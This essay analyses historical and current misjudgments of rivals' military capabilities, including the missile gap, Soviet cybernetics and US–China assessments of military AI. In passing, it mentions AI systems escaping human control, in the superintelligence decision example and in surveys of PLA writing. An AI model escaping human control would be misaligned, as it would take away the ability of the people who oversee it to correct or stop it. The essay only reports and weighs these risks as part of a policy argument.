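The missile gap was the belief, common in the United States from 1957 to 1961, that the Soviet Union was building ICBMs much faster than the Americans. The Soviets announced their first successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, less than six weeks later. In February 1959 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said that his country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". In a paper that June, the CIA accepted this as fact.

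American analysts could follow Soviet missile tests with radar and intercepted signals, but they had almost no evidence of how many missiles the Soviets had deployed. Their forecasts for two dates were wrong.

| When the forecasters made it | Whose forecast | Soviet ICBM launchers, mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1960 | Most agencies | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| Early 1960 | Air Force | 185 | 640 |
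| August 1960 | Army and Navy | About 50 | 200 |
| August 1960 | Air Force | About 200 | 700 |
| June 1961 | Most agencies | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| June 1961 | Army and Navy | "A few" | 100–200 |
| June 1961 | Air Force | At least 120 | 550 |
| September 1961 | Most agencies | 10–25 (as of September) | 75–125 |
| September 1961 | Air Force | About 50 | 250 |
| | Later count | 4 | 91 |

The September 1961 figures come from the National Intelligence Estimate *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), and the rest from the documents in Bird and Bird. The estimate gave a range of 10 to 25 launchers, but Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear adviser, later wrote that it had found "exactly four ICBMs". *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, repeats his claim. The figure of four comes from CIA analysis,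 later in the 1960s, of the whole Soviet programme.

The Air Force usually gave the highest figures, and it would have received much of the money for an American response. According to the CIA history, the 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate supported the short-term interests of the individual services. The low figures served such interests too, since the Army and Navy were competing with the Air Force for money.

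But interests can't explain most of the error. In early 1960 the Air Force's forecast for mid-1961 was within the range the other agencies had agreed on. That August even the Army and Navy expected about 50 launchers by mid-1961, more than ten times the true number. A focus on the highest estimate can't explain this either, because the lowest was also far too high. The agencies knew that the Soviets were still testing their first ICBM, the SS-6, with good results, and they all mistook this for a sign that the Soviets would deploy it widely. The SS-6 was powerful and reliable, but it was huge, its fuel could not stay in the missile for long, and it needed enormous support facilities. According to the September 1961 estimate, Soviet leaders decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller missile.

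The analysts had some evidence against a large force. Roland Inlow, who led much of the CIA's work on the problem, calculated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would take up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. He and his colleagues found no sign of activity on that scale, but they could attribute this to the large parts of the country that American spy planes had not covered. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch locations and could confirm only one, the Tyuratam test range.

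The Air Force defended its figures by arguing that the other agencies lacked critical evidence. This was a fair point in early 1960, and the same gap in evidence kept the other agencies' figures high. The argument became much weaker after August 1960, when American satellites began to photograph the Soviet Union. In 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the Americans and British, reported that Khrushchev's claims were a bluff. By September the agencies had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be, and had cut their estimate sharply. The Air Force still thought there were about 50 launchers and forecast 250 for mid-1963. The other agencies forecast 75 to 125, which was right.

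The same agencies did much better with Soviet medium-range missiles, which could reach Europe but not the United States. In September 1961 they estimated 250 to 300 launchers, essentially the same as in June, and the new evidence strongly supported the figure. They added that Soviet planners seemed to want more of these missiles than the agencies had supposed. Any general tendency to exaggerate the Soviet threat did not affect every weapon equally.

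Khrushchev made a small missile force look large for several years, and a government could probably exaggerate its military AI in the same way. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites Missy Cummings, an AI expert, warning that AI advances are relatively easy to fake. A false impression might also last longer, because satellites can't expose weak software the way they exposed the shortage of Soviet launchers.

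### Soviet cybernetics

In the early 1960s some American officials feared that the Soviet Union would use computers to run its entire economy. Soviet scientists had enthusiastically taken up cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, after Stalin's death, and in 1961 the Communist Party included it in its programme for building communism. Some of these scientists proposed a nationwide network of computer centres to plan production.

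Baltic Worlds' *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009) describes how the alarm spread. On 15 October 1962 John Ford, who led a CIA task force on cybernetics, was briefing senior officials at the defence secretary's house when news arrived of Soviet missiles in Cuba. Five days later, during the crisis, President Kennedy's adviser Arthur Schlesinger wrote that an "all-out Soviet commitment to cybernetics" would give the Soviets "a tremendous advantage". He concluded that "we are finished" if the United States went on neglecting the subject.

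The CIA's *Artificial-Intelligence Research in the USSR* (1964) is an early open-source assessment of a rival's AI, based mainly on published Soviet literature. The CIA judged Soviet research to be about as advanced as American research and likely to progress at least as fast. It added that Soviet engineers would probably be able to build the equipment when theories turned into designs.

The judgement about research may have been fair, since Soviet mathematicians were excellent and American AI research was only a few years old. But theoretical papers are poor evidence that a country can build and use the equipment, and the Soviet Union had very few computers. Lithuania had nine in 1968. A Moscow institute founded in 1963 to develop the national economic network didn't get its first computer until 1967. It had to install the computer in a local high school, and its first network had two machines.

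Jervis's point about unity fits this case. According to Baltic Worlds, CIA analysts apparently mistook the scientists' enthusiasm for government policy. But officials who stood to lose power if computers planned the economy delayed the reform until it died. When the institute's economists asked the defence ministry to share the network it was building, the ministry replied, "If we cooperate, neither of us will get any money."

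Baltic Worlds says that CIA analysts "wildly overestimated" the threat, but this is truer of some of their reports than of others. A 1964 report said that engineers were already drawing up plans for the network's centre, on a site chosen in Moscow. The CIA's *Major Developments in the Sovbloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (1966) was more careful. It reported accelerating progress and more than 100 newly observed computer centres, but said that the Soviets were still at an early stage with the network. Ford wrote to Schlesinger as a private citizen because the CIA had taken no official position.

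Other experts advising the same government were sceptical. Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to set up a panel on the subject. The economist Kenneth Arrow, one of its members, thought Soviet mathematical planning went no further than what American companies were already doing. Herbert Simon, a leading AI researcher who took part in the panel's work, recalled that American AI research "would have had all the funding it could possibly use" if the panel had called the Soviet project dangerous. Instead, he said, it called the CIA's document a "fairy story". The Pentagon still began to fund AI research lavishly in 1963. Simon's account flatters him, but it suggests that experts don't always exaggerate a threat when they would profit from doing so.

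### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year government effort to build a new kind of computer for AI that could reason from large stores of knowledge and understand ordinary language. The announcement set off a global AI arms race that lasted more than a decade, according to Garvey (2020) in *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race*. *Project START*, an article in a computing journal, describes the MCC research consortium in the United States, the ESPRIT programme in Europe and the Alvey programme in Britain as responses to "Japan's challenge".

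The American military responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. Donahue writes in *The Next Generation Computer* that the United States "followed suit" with it after Japan's announcement. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* describes a ten-year, billion-dollar programme whose planned products included an automated assistant for Air Force pilots, battle-management software for the Navy and robotic vehicles for the Army.

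Japan was only part of the justification for DARPA's AI programme. DARPA's October 1983 plan, *Strategic Computing*, opens with "certain critical problems in defense". Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* credits DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, with much of the success in selling the programme, because he was willing to name specific military applications. DARPA might have won money for AI without Japan, though probably less.

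Anyone who read the Japanese plan as a forecast overestimated Japan. The project built several experimental computers but ended in 1992 without the breakthrough it had promised. Fear of Japan was understandable in 1983, when Japanese companies were beating American ones in cars and memory chips. The AI pioneer John McCarthy began his draft *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), about a book that warned of the Japanese challenge, by noting that Japan had replaced the Soviet Union as the world's second industrial power.

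The Fifth Generation case is weak evidence that states overestimate their enemies. Japan was an American ally, and its own planners were just as mistaken about what the project would achieve. Strategic Computing, the American program, also fell far short of its goals for machine intelligence, so Americans evidently overestimated their own AI too. Both countries may have been too optimistic about the kind of AI that was fashionable in 1983.

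### The Soviet bomb, Sputnik and DeepSeek

Some equally well-known mistakes were underestimates. In July 1948, and again a year later, American intelligence judged that the Soviet Union could not have an atomic bomb before mid-1950 and would most probably have one in mid-1953. The Soviets tested their first bomb on 29 August 1949. On 20 September, before analysts had identified the test, a CIA memorandum still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date.

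American intelligence's best estimate for the date of the first Soviet atomic bomb was almost four years too late. Even the earliest date it thought possible was most of a year too late, so a planner who had prepared for that date would still not have been ready. The Americans had underestimated how quickly the Soviets would find uranium, and they did not know how much Soviet spies had learned from the American bomb project.

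Sputnik surprised the American public much more than it surprised intelligence officials, though it is usually remembered as a similar failure. A National Intelligence Estimate in March 1957 said that the Soviets could orbit a satellite that year and would probably try to be first. That summer a Soviet magazine for radio amateurs published the satellite's transmission frequencies, but few Americans were looking for such information in Russian sources.

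After Sputnik, American estimates of Soviet missile forces rose. In December 1957 US intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet ICBM programme had an extremely high priority and might even be a crash programme. They dropped that idea in 1959, after the Soviets had run far fewer tests than a panel of outside experts had expected. The embarrassment of Sputnik may have helped to create the belief in a missile gap, because people who have just underestimated a rival are likely to believe the next alarming report about it.

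In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said the United States was probably two or three years ahead of China in AI. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. It performed about as well as o1, which OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. On 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, at the time the largest one-day loss for any company.

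Investors could have anticipated R1 from open sources. DeepSeek had let the public try a preview in November, and in December it had published a detailed report on V3, the model underneath. Many people then overcorrected. They read DeepSeek's figure of about $5.6 million for V3's final training run as the cost of the whole project, although it left out earlier research and experiments. People can also use an underestimate to lobby for a policy. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said R1 showed that President Trump had been right to revoke his predecessor's order on AI. R1 was a reason to think better of Chinese developers, but it revealed hardly anything about the PLA because it was a civilian model.

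### Forecasts of AI progress

The largest recent error about AI in general was also an underestimate. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The public expected far too little progress, as did superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Todd had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

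Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but they came closer than most. They have an interest in making AI sound impressive, so their relative accuracy gives some support to the reply that people with a stake in AI may know more about it.

Todd's finding is about forecasts of what the best models anywhere would be able to do. An error in those forecasts applies to both sides, so it doesn't show that governments underestimate each other's armies. The forecasts also concerned the future, whereas an estimate of a rival's forces is mostly about the present. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Military capability is more like these effects than like a test score, because it also depends on many people changing how they work.

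The finding still matters for forecasts of military AI. An analyst predicting what a rival's drones will be able to recognise in 2029 has to guess how good AI in general will be by then, and recent guesses have usually been too low. The same analyst could easily overestimate how many units will have the drones.

Someone who saw only AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) would conclude instead that people expect too much of AI. The list records the "loudest" public predictions. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, only one had come true. The failures included predictions that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and that it would soon make radiologists obsolete. But five predictions are far too few to outweigh Todd's evidence, and people probably notice a prediction because it is extreme.

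### General bias or famous cases?

The history of military estimates has the same selection problem, because historians write more about mistakes than about accurate estimates. They have studied the missile gap, which didn't exist, partly because the mistake was expensive. The famous mistakes include both overestimates and underestimates. Scientists feared a German atomic bomb that was never close to completion, and in 2022 many Western officials expected Russia to take Kyiv within days. But Russian leaders badly underestimated Japan in 1904, and American officials expected the first Soviet atomic bomb later than it came.

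Overestimates can seem more common than they are if historians write about them more often than underestimates. Suppose that out of 100 estimates, 60 were about right, 20 were far too high and 20 were far too low. If historians write about ten of the overestimates, because they led to costly weapons, and only four of the underestimates, readers will think overestimates are two and a half times as common.

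A fair count would need a complete set of estimates, chosen before anyone checked how they had turned out, such as every figure for a foreign weapon in a country's declassified national estimates over 20 years. Researchers would need to separate best estimates from planning assumptions, and to compare them with reliable figures from the rival's archives or later inspections. They should measure errors as ratios, so that estimating 20 launchers when there were ten counts the same as estimating 200 when there were 100. They should not count successive estimates of the same weapon as independent cases, since these often repeat the same mistake, as the nine forecasts in the missile gap table do.

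The count would also need to include capabilities that nobody had estimated. If no analyst knew about a rival's weapon, the archives will contain no low estimate of it. Leaving such cases out would make overestimation look more common than it is. This problem would be severe for AI, because companies hold back strong models and armies can easily hide software.

Without such a count, nobody can say whether states overestimate their rivals more often than they underestimate them, but the cases here suggest a narrower pattern. Observers underestimated how soon a rival would achieve something for the first time, as with the bomb, Sputnik and R1, and overestimated how widely a rival would put an achievement into use, as with the missile gap and the cybernetics scare. The Soviet Union tested an ICBM before the United States did, and its cybernetic theory was good, but it had few missiles and hardly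 any computers. Half a dozen famous cases can't establish a rule, and the Fifth Generation project doesn't fit the pattern, because Japan failed at the research itself.

The pattern has a plausible explanation, though. A small, talented group can make a breakthrough without outsiders noticing, while fielding depends on factories, training and budgets, where delays are common and outsiders miss most of them. If the pattern holds for military AI, analysts should allow for a rival demonstrating a new system sooner than they expect, and should be slow to believe that many of the rival's units can use it.

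## How China and the United States judge each other's military AI

Many Chinese military writers think the PLA is behind the US military in AI, while some prominent Americans have said China is ahead. Both could be right if they mean different uses of AI. If they mean the same use, at least one side is overestimating its rival or underestimating itself.

### What Chinese experts write about American AI

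The main evidence that Chinese experts overestimate the United States comes from Ryan Fedasiuk's 2020 CSET paper, *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities*. He studied what PLA officers, defence engineers and academics at leading Chinese universities argued about AI's effects on military capabilities and deterrence, and assessed those arguments, using 58 journal articles from 2016 to 2020. He chose journal articles partly because official plans are a poor guide to what a military is actually developing.

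Fedasiuk found that the Chinese writers he studied tended to overestimate American military AI "relative to open-source reporting", and their discussions reminded him of American fears of a missile gap. Some cited inaccurate or outdated projections of American spending and forces.

The American systems that most worried Chinese authors were the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, software that finds and exploits flaws in computer networks, and software for training and decision support. They were right that the United States had at least the missile, which American bombers could carry from late 2018, but they might have overestimated how well it picks out a ship by itself.

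Zeng (2025), in *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, quotes a sentence from a 2020 article in the Chinese magazine Military Digest that shows how easily old plans can be mistaken for new ones. According to the article, the US military proposed its "Third Offset Strategy" in 2016 and released both a national AI research plan and the "FY2009–2034 Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap" that year. But the defence secretary had introduced the Third Offset, a plan to keep the country's military lead through new technology, in late 2014. The White House, not the military, released the research plan. The Pentagon had published the roadmap in 2009 and had replaced it several times by 2020. Zeng quotes the sentence as a typical example of Chinese interest in American ideas and does not discuss these mistakes.

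Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defence University wrote in 2016 that Deep Green and AlphaGo had given Chinese experts "a lot of inspiration". Deep Green was a DARPA project from the late 2000s meant to help army commanders foresee how a battle might develop. AlphaGo was new and had just beaten a champion at the board game Go, but it was a civilian program from a London company owned by Google. Unlike Go players, who can see the whole board, commanders can't see most of what the enemy is doing.

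### Open reporting as a yardstick

Fedasiuk's measure relies on open reports, which may understate what the United States has. The US Air Force had a stealth attack aircraft, the F-117, in service from 1983 but did not acknowledge it until 1988. A Soviet officer who wrote in 1985 that the Americans had such an aircraft would have been right, even though the Pentagon had not confirmed it. Chinese authors who seem to overestimate American AI may likewise have guessed correctly about a secret programme.

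Open reports can also overstate American AI, because many repeat what companies and military offices say about their own products. A Chinese author who believed them all would pass Fedasiuk's test and still overestimate the United States.

Someone who presents a 2009 plan as one from 2016 is still using bad evidence, even if the Pentagon secretly has something better than the plan describes. Fedasiuk's study is therefore stronger evidence that some Chinese experts reason badly about American AI than that they overestimate it, and it can't show how large any overestimate is.

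Americans have the same difficulty with China, which also has models it has not made public, as Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief.

### Catching up with the United States

Zeng collected every article in the CNKI database with both "intelligent" and "military" in its title. He found 140 from 1988 to 2022, most of them by officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics. Ninety of the articles mention the United States, which the writers named more often than all other countries combined.

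In the oldest article, a 1988 piece on decision-support software, Qian Xiaojiang thought China should have "some sense of urgency" because American work was advancing quickly. Chinese experts then wrote little on the subject until 2015, after they had noticed the Third Offset. In 2017 Wang Li of the electronics group CETC wrote that the Americans were trying to widen their lead and that China "urgently needs to catch up". Hu warned that a country that fell behind in intelligentization might never catch up, because a war might come first.

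These articles are good evidence that Chinese experts compare themselves mainly with the United States, but the comparison may be fair. The US military probably was ahead in 2017, so an author who said so was probably not overestimating it. Two authors wrote that year that China also trailed Israel and Russia in putting AI to practical use. The claim about Russia looks more doubtful, given how badly its Uran-9 robot performed in Syria, though Russia had at least tried its robots in a war.

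Zeng's method probably over-represented enthusiasts, because people who write about "intelligent" warfare tend to believe in it. He found only a few sceptics, including Li Hao and Du Yanbo, who warned in 2022 against reforming the PLA on the basis of "a vague understanding of AI prospects and maximized imagination".

### Chinese complaints about Chinese AI

Sam Bresnick of CSET told Lawfare that he used to ask people in the American government and industry why they held certain beliefs about China and military AI, and was never quite satisfied with their answers. He instead spent about six months reading what Chinese experts had written. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) describes 130 journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrates on the 59 that discussed obstacles to developing or fielding military AI. PLA staff wrote 20 of these and people in the defence industry wrote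 16.

Experts from the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the PLA still keeps some of its data on paper and seldom digitises it. Others worried that the PLA had no recent combat data, and that its exercises were too small and undemanding to make up for the lack. Several doubted that its networks could carry enough drone video, or that its sensors could distinguish warships from civilian vessels in crowded waters.

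Most of the experts who wrote the 59 articles thought that the United States was ahead. But Bresnick selected these articles because they discussed obstacles, so they can't show what most Chinese experts think. Those who wrote the other 71 may have been more optimistic. He also counted some recommendations as evidence of weakness, reasoning that openly criticising the PLA can damage a career. That is sensible, but an engineer who recommends better sensors may be satisfied with the present ones.

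The Chinese and American militaries have much the same trouble protecting their networks, keeping communications working in a major war and building AI that their own people trust. A reader who knew only the Chinese complaints about these problems might conclude that the PLA was hopelessly behind.

### Americans who said that China was winning

In October 2021 Nicolas Chaillan, who had just resigned as the US Air Force's first chief software officer, told the Financial Times that the United States had "no competing fighting chance" against China in 15 to 20 years. He added that "it is already over in my opinion". The German broadcaster DW used the headline *US has lost AI race with China, ex-Pentagon chief says* (2021), which made him sound much more senior than he was.

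Chaillan soon complained that the newspaper had misquoted him. According to Overt Defense's *Former Air Force Chief Software Officer* (2021), he wrote, "I never said we lost", and said the United States would have no chance in 15 years if it didn't wake up. This is hard to reconcile with "already over". He did not withdraw his claim that China was already leading in AI and cyber.

Chaillan's evidence was mostly about the United States. TWZ's *Ex-Air Force Software Chief Eviscerates Pentagon* describes his complaints that the Pentagon put officers without relevant experience in charge of large computing projects, that some government cyber defences were at "kindergarten level", and that Google was unwilling to work for the military. He knew a lot about these problems, but they don't show whether PLA units could use AI. Raj Iyer, the US Army's chief information officer, called the claim that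 China led in military AI "absolutely not true".

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, led Project Maven, the Pentagon's early effort to use AI on drone footage, and then the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. In *Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan*, Shanahan (2023) told senators that he firmly rejected any notion that the United States had "lost" to China. In his experience, the PLA, like the US military, had trouble turning AI projects into something the whole force could use. He warned that exaggerated claims about AI and misunderstandings of other countries' progress were feeding mutual suspicion.

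American specialists on the PLA have generally been cautious. Kania (2020) found the sophistication of China's emerging AI weapons hard to evaluate. Lee wrote in *Overtaking on the Curve?* that most Chinese analysts and many foreign ones seemed to think the PLA was far from revolutionary uses of AI. CSET researchers wrote in 2026 that the PLA "is delivering" but still thought the United States had an advantage in computing power and operational experience, according to The Decoder.

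Zeng contrasts the Chinese authors he cites with a "popular narrative in Washington" that China has already overtaken the United States. Some Americans hold that view, but his examples are mostly news stories and opinion pieces, including a Reuters report on Chaillan's interview. Journalists look for striking claims, while articles in specialist journals discuss many technical problems. If Zeng had compared American military journals with the drone shows on Chinese state television, China might have seemed the more confident country.

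### Newer evidence about the PLA

The complaints that Bresnick found have persisted. In more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025, Wang and colleagues found PLA authors worrying about scarce data, inadequate algorithms and commanders who don't understand AI. They also worried about hidden backdoors in software and "information cocoons", in which a commander sees only part of the situation.

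But the PLA also wants to overtake its rivals. Fu Wanjuan, a professor at its National University of Defense Technology, wrote in 2025 that intelligentization should create "a new generational gap" with the armed forces of developed countries. Years earlier, Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi had called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors. An expert can think both that the PLA is behind today and that it will be ahead in 2040.

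Chinese experts also disagree about the dangers. Wang and colleagues found little discussion of escalation or of AI escaping human control, but Bresnick found that most of the experts he studied thought new military technology could destabilize the balance between major powers. The findings may differ because the PLA's interests changed after 2022, because censors became stricter, or because the two studies used different journals.

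In November 2026 Jones and colleagues at CSIS wrote that analyses of the PLA "overwhelmingly focus on improvements and strengths". An analyst who describes only strengths can be right about each of them, but readers will probably think the PLA is better than it is. The CSIS researchers looked for weaknesses to correct this, so their list is not a balanced estimate either. They still call China a formidable challenge and think it has improved almost across the board.

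The foreign officers call anti-submarine warfare an "Achilles' heel" of China's navy, a finding that is particularly useful because other evidence supports it. Some of the Chinese experts Bresnick cites thought that China's underwater sensors weren't good enough, and the PLA has published many requests for AI that would help it find submarines. All three sources had different reasons to mention the problem, so it is probably real, or was when they described it.

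### Why each side says it is behind

Experts may say their own country is behind for several reasons, each of which leads to different predictions. They may believe it, but they may also want money, be following rules or conventions about what to write, or be trying to mislead foreigners.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Sincere belief | Experts say the same thing when they gain nothing by it, and give details that others can check |
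| Appeal for funding | The gap looks widest in the expert's own field, and the article ends with a request |
| Censorship | Criticism of the PLA gets rarer and vaguer as controls tighten, and secret successes never appear |
| Modesty | Authors use the same humble phrases whatever the field or the year |
| Deception | Stories of weakness reach foreigners easily and don't match what the PLA buys or how its units perform |

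Appeals for funding clearly influence these assessments. The vice chairman of a Chinese sensor industry alliance wrote that China's sensors were much worse than the best foreign ones and that the state should fund companies to improve them. Fedasiuk found that Chinese experts often used the gap with the United States to justify more research and investment. In the United States, Chaillan was listed after his resignation as the founder of a cybersecurity company that sold to federal agencies, according to Verdict. Quartz's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang backtracks* reports that in November 2025 Huang said China would win the AI race, complained about excessive regulation in the West, and then backtracked.

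These people may still be sincere, and not everyone who wants a larger budget claims that the rival is ahead. Shanahan denied that the United States had lost, and in the same testimony he asked for a substantial increase in Pentagon spending on AI.

Censorship can hide both the PLA's problems and its successes. Authors who fear punishment will play down problems, so the complaints they do publish deserve extra weight. Authors who know about a successful secret system can't mention it. Researchers at Tsinghua University wrote that China's military AI was "still in its infancy" compared with that of other military powers, which Bresnick thinks is perhaps an overstatement. Modesty may explain that claim, but it is a poor explanation for a complaint about paper records.

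Deliberate deception is the least likely explanation for most of the articles. Bresnick points out that their authors were writing mainly for other Chinese defence experts, whom they would have misled too. The articles are also consistent with what the PLA has bought. And since 2023 China has made some of its research harder for foreigners to read, which would make little sense if it wanted them to believe false claims of weakness. Still, thousands of genuine articles could include a few planted ones.

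Experts on both sides may also sincerely misjudge the gap because, as Jervis noted of officials, they know their own side's troubles better than a rival's. Chaillan said he had spent his time at the Pentagon "fixing basic cloud things and laptops", but he had no such inside view of the PLA's problems. The Chinese experts Bresnick studied knew about the PLA's missing data and cited publicly reported American tests, but probably never saw the American tests that failed.

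If this explanation is right, people who have dealt with a rival's units should rate those units lower than people who have only read about them. The officers whom Jones and colleagues interviewed described many weaknesses in the PLA, but the researchers were looking for weaknesses. A better test would be to ask officers and office-based analysts the same questions about the same units.

### Overrating AI itself

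A Chinese expert may judge American forces correctly and still expect too much of AI, a possibility Takagi (2025) examined in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* Takagi, a Japanese army colonel writing in a journal of the US National Defense University, reviewed all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that the PLA Daily published in 2023. Of these, 132 mentioned AI or intelligentization, and 40 suggested using AI to help commanders make decisions.

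Some of the hopes for military AI were large. One argument was that AI might well surpass most commanders, because it had done better than 90% of candidates in the American bar exam. Another was that AI could predict future wars without learning from past ones, because AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, had learned to play Go without studying human games. But AlphaZero could do this because it knew the exact rules of Go and could play millions of games against itself, and nobody can write down the exact rules of a war over Taiwan. In 2021, *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, by Bassler and Noon, had already cited one Chinese author who predicted that Star Wars would "become a reality".

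Takagi also found plenty of caution among PLA authors. They wrote that battlefield data come without labels, that enemies will plant false data, and that uncrewed weapons might get out of control. Many thought humans would remain decisive in war. Takagi concluded that the PLA knows it may have based its reforms on an overestimate of AI. He thinks it is going ahead anyway because it expects AI to create new kinds of warfare in which many present problems no longer matter. At least one article compared these problems to horse manure in London, which was a serious problem until cars replaced horses.

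Almost everyone underestimated AI's progress after 2023, so it is now harder to accuse these writers of expecting too much from AI in general. Takagi's warning about war holds up better. In the 1920s, the Italian strategist Giulio Douhet and others expected bombing alone to win wars. Aircraft improved greatly, but no country in the Second World War surrendered solely because of strategic bombing.

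Errors about a rival and errors about technology can multiply. Suppose a Chinese staff officer believes that planning software saves an American headquarters nine hours a day and that 50 headquarters have it, when it actually saves three hours and only ten have it. The officer thinks the Americans are saving 450 hours a day, but they are saving 30. Learning the correct number of headquarters would lower the estimate to 90 hours, which is still three times too high. The officer would probably overrate the PLA's own software too, and so might still be right about which side was ahead.

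### From journal authors to leaders

Xi Jinping can see secret estimates that journal authors can't, and these may make American AI look stronger or weaker than the journals do. During the missile gap controversy, President Eisenhower had seen spy-plane photographs that gave him reason to doubt American newspaper reports. A Soviet analyst who relied on those newspapers would have misjudged Eisenhower's views.

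The journal authors may know little about secret programmes on either side. Bresnick notes that even those who work for the PLA may be unaware of its latest systems or forbidden to write about them. He does not say whether the authors influence anyone in the PLA.

Some authors reach a larger audience. An article on AlphaGo that Hu Xiaofeng wrote with two colleagues was the most cited and most downloaded of the 140 that Zeng studied. *PLA Daily Translation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how the PLA Daily gave Hu and Rong Ming a full page in January 2025 to discuss what artificial general intelligence would mean for war. The newspaper's editors evidently thought that officers should read Hu's views, but that doesn't show that Xi agrees with those views.

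Leaders' actions are sometimes better evidence than journal articles. Many Chinese strategists took two 2016 White House reports on AI as a sign that the United States was making AI a national strategy, and in July 2017 Beijing published a national AI plan of its own. Zeng reports that foreign analysts noticed many similarities between the Chinese and American documents. Chinese officials had therefore probably read the same reports as the journal authors. But some of China's AI initiatives began before 2016, as Zeng acknowledges, and a government can copy a rival's plan without overestimating the rival.

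American actions are just as ambiguous. Lee attributes the American measures against China's technology in late 2022 to fear of its potential. A government might have taken them either because it thought it was behind and wanted to catch up or because it thought it was ahead and wanted to stay there. President Trump said in 2026 that the United States was leading everybody in AI.

Historians may one day be able to compare the journals with the secret estimates that leaders received. The two probably share some mistakes, because the officers who draft the estimates learn their trade partly from journals. If one of them had presented the 2009 roadmap as a new American plan in a secret briefing, Xi could have read the same error there.

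## Whether overestimating a rival causes an arms race

If a Chinese officer mistakes a 2009 American plan for a new one, the mistake matters little unless China builds something because of it. Many writers on military AI fear a worse result, in which each side keeps building in response to the other.

### What counts as an arms race

Scharre (2021) argues in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that military AI does not yet qualify as an arms race. He uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which requires abnormal growth in the military spending of states with roughly comparable capabilities, caused by their rivalry and not by domestic pressure. Wallace put normal growth at 4% to 5% a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10%, sometimes as high as 20% to 25%.

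Scharre accepts that the United States and China are the kind of rivals that could have an arms race, but he thinks they spend too little on military AI to be in one. Bloomberg Government estimated American defence research on AI at $5 billion in fiscal 2020, about 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget. Scharre adds that AI isn't a weapon and is more like electricity than a missile.

He is probably right that AI was not driving total defence spending in 2020. But a share of 0.7% doesn't show how fast AI spending was growing. If it had been doubling every year, one could reasonably have called that a race in military AI, even though the amount was too small to have much effect on total spending. The figure is also six years old.

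Scharre prefers the term "security dilemma", which means that steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe. The political scientist Charles Glaser has pointed out that this isn't obviously bad, since a rival that feels less safe may also be less willing to attack. It becomes harmful if the rival responds and both states end up poorer and no safer, or in more danger than before.

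States can also compete to be first with a new technology rather than to have the most weapons. The main danger in such a race is that they skip tests to save time. Fear of a rival could therefore lead a state to field unsafe AI even if its defence budget does not grow abnormally.

### The argument in five premises

The claim that overestimates cause arms races is really a chain of five claims:

1. State A overestimates state B's military AI.
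2. A's leaders believe the overestimate.
3. They build more than they otherwise would because of it.
4. B notices and builds more in response.
5. Accurate information would have prevented the spiral.

All five have to be true. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about 33%.

Nobody has shown that states generally overestimate their rivals, so anyone who uses the argument has to show that one state has overestimated another in the case at hand. This is difficult because leaders see secret estimates and may repeat an alarming public figure because it is useful, which makes it hard to know what they believe. According to Lawfare, Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, ordered the military to put AI into a variety of systems and said that military AI would be a race in which "speed wins". He may well believe it, but he could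 have given the same order with an accurate estimate of China's military.

An overestimate can change a decision. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses the example of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly everything. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance that a superintelligence it builds would escape control, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If it regards the two outcomes as equally bad, it will build. If the true chance of a Chinese superintelligence were only 5%, an accurate estimate would reverse the decision.

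An overestimate can also discourage a state from building its own military AI. A government that thinks it is hopelessly behind may give up or spend its money on something else. And many governments would have bought the same drones even without an overestimate, because drones are cheap and useful.

State B can respond only to what it notices about State A. It can easily see a new data centre or a fleet of drones, but not a better targeting model. B may therefore respond to A's speeches and budgets, which are poor guides to A's capability. B may also have been planning to build more all along, in which case its build-up would only look like a response to A.

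The last premise is the most demanding, because A has to believe the accurate information and also find it reassuring. A government that learns its rival has 10 working drone swarms rather than 40 may relax, or it may decide that it now has a chance to get ahead.

### Richardson's equations

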